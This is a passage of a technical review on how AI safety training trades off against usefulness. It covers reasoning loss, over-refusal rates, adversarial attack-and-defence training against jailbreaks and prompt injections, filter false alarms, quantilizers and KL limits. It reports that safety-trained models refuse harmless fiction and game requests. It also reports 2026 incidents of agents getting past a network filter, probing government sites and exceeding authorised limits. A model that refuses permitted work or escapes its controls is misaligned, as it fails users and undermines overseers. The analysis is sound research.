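|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, reworded | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, reworded | 42.3% | 98.4% |

Training on the original DirectRefusal examples made the model almost perfectly safe on these tests but lowered its reasoning score by 39 points. On one set of 500 maths problems, its score fell from 81.4 to 10.2 per cent.

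Xie and colleagues blame the source of the examples, most of which other models had written in a style that s1.1-7B would rarely produce. Making improbable text probable requires a larger change to the model than making likely text slightly more likely, and the change can affect answers that have nothing to do with safety. The researchers reduced this problem by asking the model to put each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If the reworded version was too long or commented on the instructions, they used the original instead. The reworded examples keep the model near its starting policy, as a KL penalty does.

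Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers used more of the original DirectRefusal examples, the model's answers to maths problems became less like its old ones and its accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent. When they kept the number of examples at 600 and raised the reworded share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent. The second experiment is better evidence, because a model that has become bad at maths will write different answers, so the change in answers in the first experiment could be a result of the lost accuracy and not its cause. The exact figures should be treated with caution, because both experiments appear to include a condition with 600 original examples, but the accuracies given for it differ.

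Rewording also made the model somewhat less safe. On a test of attempts to trick the model, the share of safe responses fell from 98.8 per cent with the original DirectRefusal examples to 91.2 per cent with the reworded ones. The pattern was similar in a model with 32 billion parameters. The original examples cut its reasoning score from 68.4 to 47.0 per cent, and rewording raised it to 60.1 per cent, but the share of safe responses to the same attacks fell from 91.6 to 82.0 per cent.

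Xie and colleagues got the best result by freezing the 7-billion-parameter model's weights and training only a small set of added ones. Trained this way on reworded examples, the model gave safe responses 98.7 per cent of the time and showed no measurable loss in reasoning, scoring 59.2 per cent. The same method with the original examples did not change the model's safety.

Sun and colleagues instead protect reasoning during the training itself. Every training step moves the model's weights in some direction. Call the direction that would most improve safety s, and the one that would most improve reasoning r. If the product s·r is negative, the safety step would damage reasoning, so they remove the part of it that conflicts:

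corrected s = s − (s·r / r·r) × r

In a hypothetical model with only two weights, suppose reasoning improves along r = (1, 0) and the safety step is s = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so the corrected step is (0, 2). The correction keeps the full change to the second weight, which does not affect reasoning, and removes the change to the first, which would have made reasoning worse.

This protection is exact only for very small steps. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining loss is at most a sum that grows with the square of each step's size. The protection is also limited to the reasoning problems used to calculate r. Sun and colleagues select the problems that conflict least with the safety step, so that the correction removes less of it. As a result, the abilities that conflict most with safety training probably get the least protection.

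They applied the method to versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. On five tests of maths, coding and general knowledge, the average score went from 45.9 to 47.4 per cent for the version with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 for the 7-billion version, and from 73.4 to 73.8 for the 14-billion version. These changes are too small to interpret, because one of the tests has only 30 problems and a single problem on it moves the average by two-thirds of a point. Safety scores rose by 28 to 52 points. The full model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

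The correction accounts for only part of this. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on maths and 1.2 points lower on coding. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered that model's scores by less than 4 points on average, and the other two models' scores by less than 2. Reinforcement learning may start with an advantage here because the model learns from answers it wrote itself, much as it does with reworded examples.

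Training on the same data can also reduce usefulness by very different amounts. STAR-1 lowered the score of Xie and colleagues' model by 17 points, but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter model in Sun and colleagues' comparison by only 4. The base models, tests and training settings all differed, so a loss measured with one model and one training recipe is a poor guide to safety training in general.

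### Harmless requests refused

None of these reasoning tests contains requests that look dangerous, so researchers often use XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. s1.1-7B answered all of them before safety training, but only about half after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1. Its responses then often repeated stock phrases from the training examples, such as "I should not answer this question".

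R1-ACT did better, at 81.2 per cent. Each of its examples begins with an assessment of whether the request is harmful, and in some the conclusion is that it isn't. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on just ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful requests, its safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 38.3 to 88.4 per cent, but it answered only 43.8 per cent of the XSTest prompts. A model can learn to refuse from very little data, but it also needs examples of requests it should answer.

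Adversarial training can concentrate refusals in one kind of work. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model, the attacker, to rewrite harmful requests so that another, Llama-3.1-8B, would answer them. The attacker saw no examples of known tricks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed answer and the other for keeping the original intent, so making a harmful request harmless earned it nothing.

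The researchers then trained the defender in two stages. In the first, they used reinforcement learning on about 800 plainly harmful requests and 800 of the attacker's successful rewrites. The reward was zero for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with more for a well-explained refusal. In the second, they trained the defender to imitate its own best refusals, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

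The defender was tested against five kinds of attack it had not trained on. Each response scored zero if the defender refused, and otherwise between 0 and 1 according to how convincing and specific it was. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a cut of 43 per cent. Two more rounds of attack and defence brought the cut to 76 per cent.

The defender also answered all of 100 ordinary requests. The results on XSTest, with 25 prompts of each type, were very different:

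| Type of harmless prompt | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, violent meaning | 44% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against a real group | 44% |
| Real discrimination against an invented group | 40% |
| Harmless targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
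| Harmless settings, such as games and fiction | 8% |
| All types | 44.4% |

There are so few prompts of each type that small differences between rows could be chance, but the gap between factual questions and fiction is too wide for that. Markasserithodi and colleagues report no XSTest result from before training, so the model may already have been refusing some of these prompts.

The loss of usefulness would depend heavily on who uses the model. Someone who asks for recipes and summaries might never notice it. If half of a games writer's requests resembled those in the last type, the model would refuse at least 46 per cent of their requests.

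Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the pattern. Most jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) are disguised as fiction or role play, and their attacker discovered the same disguises without help. That explains the refusals, but they still make the model less useful to people who write fiction. The researchers also acknowledge that the defender responds to a request's framing, not the user's intent. It learned a general rule from its examples, as Armstrong hoped a learner would, but the rule was too broad.

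The model also lost ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and problem-solving marked out of 10, its score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Most of the loss was in maths, science and the humanities, while coding held up fairly well. A developer who had checked only the 100 ordinary requests would have concluded that the training had not made the model less useful.

### Ways to reduce refusals

The most direct remedy is to reward a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Sun and colleagues did this with three rewards: one for reasoning that correctly finds the request harmless, one for an answer consistent with that reasoning, and one for a helpful answer. They compared the result with other safety-trained models:

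| Model | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR² without the added rewards | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with the added rewards | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The added rewards more than halved the refusals, although the model still refused nearly five times as often as the base model. They also raised the share of unsafe responses from about 1 to 4 per cent. Most chatbot developers would probably accept that trade-off, but it would be a bad one under Christiano's standard for catastrophes.

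Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, think over-refusal starts in a model's reasoning. The four open models they studied rarely explored a harmful interpretation of a request in their written reasoning. When a model did, its final answer tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar suspect that the reasoning often just justified a decision the model had already made.

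They therefore gave the reasoning and the answer opposing rewards on harmful requests. The reward for the reasoning increased with its harmfulness, up to a cap, while the answer got a higher reward for being safe. On harmless requests, they rewarded the model for being helpful. The idea is that a model that has worked out how someone could misuse an answer can better tell a dangerous request from an innocent one.

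The rewards worked only when each applied to its own part of the response. When Kim and Kumar added them together and rewarded the whole response, the answers quickly became safe but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful. This spread to harmless requests, where the answers became less helpful. With separate rewards, the reasoning became moderately more harmful and the answers stayed safe.

The final model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. A model trained only on the safety of its answers scored 0.892, and one trained on the summed rewards scored 0.910. These gains are modest, and a model can score fairly well on this measure while failing one of the two tasks. The measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared scores. A model that refused everything would score 1 for safety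 and 0 for answering, for a combined score of 0.71. A harmonic mean, which Sun and colleagues use, would give it zero.

The two groups also disagree about what safe reasoning is. Sun and colleagues count harmful content in the reasoning as a failure even if the model then refuses, because a reader could use it. Kim and Kumar reward such content. Their approach may suit a chatbot that keeps its reasoning hidden, but it would make that reasoning harder to monitor for signs of bad intent, since the model would regularly write harmful plans it wasn't going to follow.

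*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. This works badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. Safe-completion training instead bases the reward on the answer's helpfulness and safety together, so the model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules.

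Suppose someone asks how a particular explosive works, and the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. A full recipe might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.09. A refusal might score 0.1 and 1, giving 0.1. An explanation of the chemistry without quantities or instructions might score 0.6 and 0.95, giving 0.57. Training would favour the explanation, which is what a chemistry student needs, and the model wouldn't have to guess who was asking.

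OpenAI reported that the method made models both safer on dual-use requests and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. But someone could still assemble a dangerous answer from several harmless ones, and the method depends on a grader that can recognise dangerous detail. It also suits text better than actions, because a chatbot can explain only part of a procedure, whereas an agent can't safely carry out only part of a task such as deleting a database.

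### Agents that must finish the job

An agent that finds a prompt injection in an emailed invoice has to ignore the injection and still pay the invoice. Researchers therefore measure both the attack success rate and benign utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker produces a better defence. The study used two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn to write prompt injections through reinforcement learning. Against a small agent, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 per cent of 560 training tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33 per cent. Against Llama-8B, PISmith's rate was 27 per cent and RL-Hammer's was 25 per cent.

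The researchers used the successful attacks to train both agents in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without obeying the injection. In imitation training, it learned to copy what the original agent did on the same task without an injection. They then measured benign utility on 97 new tasks and tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack worked best. PIPETTE is He and colleagues' own attacker.

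| Training | Attacks from | Qwen3-4B: benign utility | Qwen3-4B: attack success | Llama-8B: benign utility | Llama-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.86% | – | 40.21% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 54.64% | 27.5% | 29.90% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | PISmith | 60.82% | 47.5% | 25.77% | 27.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | PIPETTE | 59.79% | 20.0% | 35.05% | 10.0% |
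| Imitation | RL-Hammer | 49.48% | 15.0% | 15.46% | 15.0% |
| Imitation | PISmith | 53.61% | 12.5% | 16.49% | 20.0% |
| Imitation | PIPETTE | 58.76% | 2.5% | 29.90% | 5.0% |

Each task counts for about one percentage point. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 60 tasks and Llama-8B completed 39. After reinforcement learning on the two existing attackers' prompts, Qwen3-4B completed one or seven fewer, depending on the attacker. Llama-8B completed 10 or 14 fewer, a loss of between a quarter and just over a third. Imitation reduced both agents' totals by more, and Llama-8B then completed only 15 or 16 tasks.

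The imitation results complicate Xie and colleagues' explanation, because the trained agent imitated actions that the original agent had produced. Training on a model's own outputs is therefore not always enough to preserve its ability. He and colleagues suggest that imitation shows an agent one correct path but gives it no feedback when it strays. The agent might also learn to stop whenever a document contains anything that sounds like an instruction, as many harmless documents do.

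PISmith was the more successful attacker, but training on its attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The reason, He and colleagues think, is that PISmith found a few tricks and repeated them in different words. Thousands of such attacks may teach an agent to resist only those few tricks. Markasserithodi and colleagues found something similar with chatbots. When they replaced their attacker's prompts with prompts from a single known method, the defender resisted that method well but cut the average score across all five attacks by only 29 per cent, compared with 43 per cent with the original prompts.

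To get more variety, He and colleagues have a language model describe how each successful attack works, for example by pretending that the user's task is already complete. They break these descriptions down into a set of basic strategies, which they update during training. The attacker's reward for novelty is

success × (1 − how well the known strategies explain the attack)

where success is 1 or 0. Rewording an old trick therefore earns almost nothing extra. Training on these attacks gave the lowest attack success in all four comparisons. The new attacker also collected the most examples, so variety may not be the whole reason.

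The researchers then changed the agent's training to protect its usefulness. A reward for the whole task can't tell an agent which of its many steps went wrong. An agent that resists an injection but gives up on the invoice gets zero, just like one that sends the money to a thief. In the new method, the agent first checks whether the document it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The researchers also score each word or part of a word that the agent writes:

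score = log(probability if told to ignore the injection / probability if told to obey it)

The score is positive for text that belongs to the user's task and negative for text that serves the attacker. If a phrase is four times as likely when the agent has been told to ignore the injection, its score is about 1.4. The agent receives these scores only during training, when the researchers know where the injection is.

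With the full method, Qwen3-4B finished 63 tasks and Llama-8B finished 40, both slightly more than before training. The step-by-step scores seem to have helped, since Qwen3-4B finished 59 without them, one fewer than before training. Two larger agents, Qwen3.6-27B and gpt-oss-20b, each finished one fewer task with the full method. With an earlier defence, Qwen3.6-27B had finished nine fewer.

Training also made the agents much harder to attack. In the stronger of two searches that revised their attacks up to about 250 times, the success rate fell from 70 to 5 per cent against Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5 to 10 per cent against gpt-oss-20b. But Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task less often during these attacks, in 87.5 or 90 per cent of cases depending on the search, compared with 97.5 per cent before training.

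This is the best evidence so far that adversarial training can leave an agent almost as useful as it was. But the adaptive attacks covered only 40 tasks and were written by a model with 4 billion parameters. He and colleagues also ran a single round of attack and defence, so they didn't train a new attacker against the finished agents, which is the test that KataGo kept failing in Go.

A defence can also preserve benign utility but make the agent less useful under attack. With PromptGuard, a separate program that screens what an agent reads, Qwen3-4B completed 62 of the 97 ordinary tasks, two more than without it. But PromptGuard discards the whole of any document it flags, so anyone able to plant an injection could stop the agent from working. During simple, pre-written attacks, the agent completed only 26 per cent of its users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 44 per cent with no defence.

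### When harmful actions are rare

A filter that looks accurate can still be costly if most of what it checks is harmless. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and 10 of them are harmful. A filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest:

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 harmless actions stopped

Only about one stop in 1,100 is then justified. Reviewing each stop for one minute would take a person about 167 hours, and the reviewer would soon expect every stop to be a mistake. For half of the stops to be justified, the filter could stop no more than one harmless action in about 110,000.

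The loss also builds up over a long task. If the filter has an independent 1 per cent chance of stopping each harmless action, a task of 50 such actions has a 60 per cent chance of running without interruption, and one of 200 has a 13 per cent chance. The rate of false alarms therefore has to fall as people give agents longer tasks.

Developers can reduce this loss by sending each stopped action to a slower, more accurate check. If that check cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms, people would have about 100 harmless actions left to review. The check would not catch the harmful action that the filter missed. Lowering the filter's threshold might catch that action, but it would also stop more harmless work. Redwood made that trade-off with its injury filter.

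### Computing and delay

The amount of computing needed for safety training varies widely. Markasserithodi and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card, while Sun and colleagues used 1,024 processors to train the largest version of DeepSeek-R1. A strong attacker can also require a lot of computing, as OpenAI found with GPT-Red.

In 2026, the most visible delays came after training had failed to prevent bad behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, Axios reported in August. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments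 for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

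On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had begun releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, so for as long as the delay lasts, customers lose the whole improvement between the two versions but nothing more. A slightly less capable version that reliably stayed within its limits might have been more useful to them.

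## Is some loss of usefulness mathematically unavoidable?

Measurements show how much particular training methods reduce usefulness, and a better method might reduce it less. A theorem could show that any method would cause some loss.

Ruling out harmful policies can itself reduce usefulness, as it did for the best delivery car that never raced through a residential street. Researchers have tried to prove either that safety must reduce usefulness further or that it doesn't have to.

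### Evidence that an attacker can fake

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* in which no program can be very accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. It has one strong feature, which equals the class with probability p and otherwise equals the opposite class. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the class, where η is small.

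Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature points to the right class only 51 per cent of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does so 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature alone is right 95 per cent of the time, so ordinary training favours the weak ones.

The attacker may change each feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. Subtracting 0.06 from every weak feature of a +1 input moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, exactly as in the other class. The same change can't disguise the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a program still gets right when the attacker makes the most damaging change allowed. For any program with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ, Tsipras and colleagues proved that

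robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the cap is 19 per cent. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary inputs. The strong feature is wrong in 500 of them, and the program must follow the weak features to get those right. An accuracy of 99 per cent allows 100 errors, so the program can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those 500 cases. The attacker then reverses the weak features of every input. In 9,500 cases the strong feature is right and the weak ones are now wrong, and the program can't distinguish these from the original 500. It therefore follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them and gets at most 1,900 right. If it made its 100 errors on other inputs instead, it would get even fewer right under attack.

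The cap rises to 76 per cent if the program's ordinary accuracy drops to 96 per cent, and to 95 per cent if it drops to 95. A program that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95 per cent cap, so full protection lowers ordinary accuracy by about five points. More training data can't reduce this loss, because it comes from the task itself. If the strong feature were right 99 per cent of the time, the loss would be about one point, and if it were always right, there would be no loss.

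Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while standard tests let attackers change each pixel by at most 0.031. Three other collections showed the same pattern, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

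"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is right on every image and stays right after any change smaller than r. The classifier assigns each image to the nearest class, which works because a changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the size of the change usually made in an attack.

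The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Constructing it requires knowing the full extent of each class, and developers have only samples. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8 per cent accuracy, which fell to zero under attack. Adversarial training gave 83.5 per cent, which fell to 43.5 per cent under attack. The adversarially trained network scored 99.8 per cent on its training images, and about 93 per cent when they were attacked, so most of the difficulty was in making it robust on new images.

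Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced this difficulty. On SVHN, a set of digit photographs, one robust method with dropout reached 95.2 per cent ordinary accuracy but only 55.2 per cent under attack. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7 per cent ordinary accuracy. These figures are from 2020, but *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also describes robust classifiers that generalise well as hard to learn, and stresses how much training data they need.

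*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, which are patterns that help prediction in one environment and fail in another. It proposes relying on features that cause the outcome instead. But in Tsipras and colleagues' task, a program that ignored the weak features would still lose about five points on ordinary inputs, though developers may well prefer it.

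An agent that reads email faces a problem closer to the constructed task than to the image collections. A fraudster can copy a genuine invoice word for word, so genuine and fraudulent text overlap completely and no training on text alone can separate them. The agent needs evidence that the fraudster can't fake, such as the supplier's confirmation by phone. The unavoidable loss then depends on how often that evidence is missing or wrong, and on how long it takes to get.

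### Choosing from the best actions at random

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the risk tolerance for catastrophes, looked for a way to limit harm without knowing which actions are harmful. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, quotes her example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. The AI might crash the market because its instructions don't count a crash as a loss.

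Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, doesn't simply take the highest-scoring action. It starts from a trusted policy, such as the way people usually act, and ranks that policy's actions by expected score. It keeps the best fraction q and picks from them at random, in proportion to the trusted policy's own probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the exact formula. Leaving aside ties at the cut-off, it is

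new probability = trusted probability / q above the cut-off, and 0 below it

No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the trusted policy. Multiplying each action's harm by its probability and adding up the results gives, as long as harm is never negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted policy

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random choice is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might select the rotten one.

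Suppose that the scores of a trusted policy's actions follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that one action in a million is catastrophic.

| q | Average score | Highest possible chance of catastrophe per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 77 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 1 in 100 |

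Each tenfold cut in q weakens the guarantee tenfold and raises the score by less than the previous cut did. The right-hand column shows the worst case, in which every catastrophic action scores above the cut-off. If catastrophic actions scored badly, a smaller q would make the agent safer.

Designers who don't know which actions are harmful can't count on that. Any action could be the harmful one, so to guarantee at most c times the trusted policy's harm, they have to keep each action's probability to at most c times its probability under the trusted policy. The highest-scoring policy under that limit gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/c. Designers with no information about which actions are harmful therefore can't avoid this trade-off. If they could identify the catastrophic actions, they could remove them and make q as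 small as they liked.

If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the guarantee becomes much weaker on long tasks because the factors of 1/q multiply. With q = 0.1, a particular six-step plan could become up to a million times as probable as under the trusted policy, so a one-in-a-million disaster could become a certainty. Choosing once among whole plans avoids this, but the trusted policy must then produce whole plans worth choosing.

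*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the benefits of making an agent optimise less strongly are unlikely to outweigh the drawbacks, because the methods for doing so restrict all its planning and execution, including harmless work. It also describes training that ignores outcomes beyond a set time horizon, which needn't reduce performance over shorter periods.

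### What a KL limit allows

Developers more often use the KL penalty to keep a policy near its starting point. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out exactly how much reward a policy can gain this way. If training finds the best policy for a penalty of strength λ (called β earlier), then for any prompt

gain in average reward = λ × (KL of new policy from old + KL of old policy from new)

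The proof uses the formula for the best policy, in which the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one equals reward/λ minus a constant. This logarithm averages to the first divergence when the answers come from the new policy, and to minus the second divergence when they come from the old policy. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the constant and gives the result.

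In the earlier three-action example with a penalty of 1, the divergences are 0.20 and 0.15, and the average learned reward rises by 0.35, from 0.40 to 0.75, while the true value falls.

No policy can get more of the chosen reward at the same KL divergence, so this trade-off is also unavoidable. But it is between reward and closeness to the starting policy, and closeness is only a rough measure of retained ability. Suppose a model begins one answer in a thousand with "Certainly", and training makes it begin every answer that way and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is 6.9, although the model has lost no ability. The model trained on legal questions, by contrast, became much less accurate while its KL divergence was still below 0.01.

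Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared common methods with this limit on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n sampling came close to it, while the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well short. Some of the loss of usefulness in today's reinforcement learning therefore comes from the algorithm. However, best-of-n requires the model to write n answers to each prompt.

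Best-of-n also provides some of the quantilizer's protection. It can select an answer only if it appears among the n samples, so no answer becomes more than n times as probable as it was under the trusted policy. A KL limit alone protects much less against rare disasters. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 from the trusted policy, and if the trusted policy takes an action once in a million times, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 times. Another policy with the same divergence could take that action 38 per cent of the time.

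### When the trusted policy is an imitation

The discussion so far has assumed that the trusted policy is available for comparison. Developers of language models usually have only an imitation of it, a model trained to predict what people write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that keeping an agent close to an imitator may not keep it close to the people being imitated.

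For example, suppose a human operator never deletes the company's database, but an imitator that can't rule out deletion gives it a probability of one in a million. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the operator.

The main theorem is about an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human actions it has seen. It starts by giving each program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which favours simple explanations, and adjusts the weights to fit the data. A reinforcement learner maximises a utility function U under a limit on its total KL divergence from this imitator. Cohen and colleagues assume that nearly maximal utility is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to keep getting reward is to take control of how it is given.

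Let E be any event that has never happened before. Once it happens, some policy can come as close as we like to the highest utility attainable under the imitator's own predictions. That policy's KL divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, v is the utility to be exceeded, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant.

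Suppose we add an instruction to any program that imitates the human well, telling it to start maximising U once E happens. This adds about Δ bits to the program's length. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no data from before E can lower the altered program's weight in the imitator below 2^−Δ times the original's. If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would assign a probability of about one in a million to the human switching to maximising U. A learner with a total KL limit of 20 bits could make that switch with certainty.

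More human data barely helps. The amount of data doesn't appear in the formula, and it matters only because simple events gradually stop being new. The complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

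They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and another model rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 nats in one case and 20 in the other (a nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm). In both cases the agent learned to say little or nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent could reliably earn that much when both stayed silent.

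The agent used much of its KL allowance early in the conversation to switch to silence, and staying silent then used little more of it. Under a limit of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers stay silent even that often when a student says, for example, "I didn't want to bother you." When GPT-3.5 was used to compare transcripts, it rated the original model above the agent with the smaller allowance 85 per cent of the time, and above the agent with the larger allowance 89 per cent of the time.

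This is evidence that a learner can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out, though the silent teacher was unhelpful rather than catastrophic. The result doesn't confirm the whole theorem, which requires an imitator that no computer could run and a learner able to find dangerous strategies.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the human that are still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The probability left over goes to asking for help. Suppose that three hypotheses remain:

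| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Search | 40% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Delete files | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 25% |

If the true description of the human is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the human, so the agent will never delete the files if the human never would. Designers can widen the set to make it as likely as they wish that the true description stays in it, provided the imitator started with that description among its candidates. But a wider set leaves more disagreement, which leads to more requests for help.

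The proposal builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which proves a limit on those requests. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the total is finite. This gives a bound on the average rate of questions that falls with the cube root of the number of steps, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as many steps. Like the agents that Plaut and colleagues studied, this one needs less and less help, but someone may have to remain available.

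Asking for help makes the agent less useful, and keeping it close to human behaviour could also prevent it from using abilities that people lack. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues say their approach could lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but they don't show how to achieve the best possible performance.

### Prompts that bring back bad behaviour

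Training may make harmful behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions a suitable prompt can then bring it back. They treat a language model as a mixture:

model = α × badly behaved component + (1 − α) × well-behaved component

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. A behaviour score runs from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The bad component must keep an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever the prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from the good one, in the sense that the average KL divergence between their next sentences stays above a number β however much text the bad component has already produced. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty strength.)

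If these conditions hold, then for any small ε some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The theorem works because a model uses its prompt to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Each sentence that is more typical of the bad component multiplies that component's weight, so reducing α through training increases the required prompt length only logarithmically.

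For open Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a length of one to seven sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add at most about one and a half sentences, as would choosing the best of a thousand answers. In an experiment on agreeableness, Llama 2's chat model lost its trained behaviour after a few sentences, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The researchers couldn't extract the model's real components, so they used separately trained models as substitutes.

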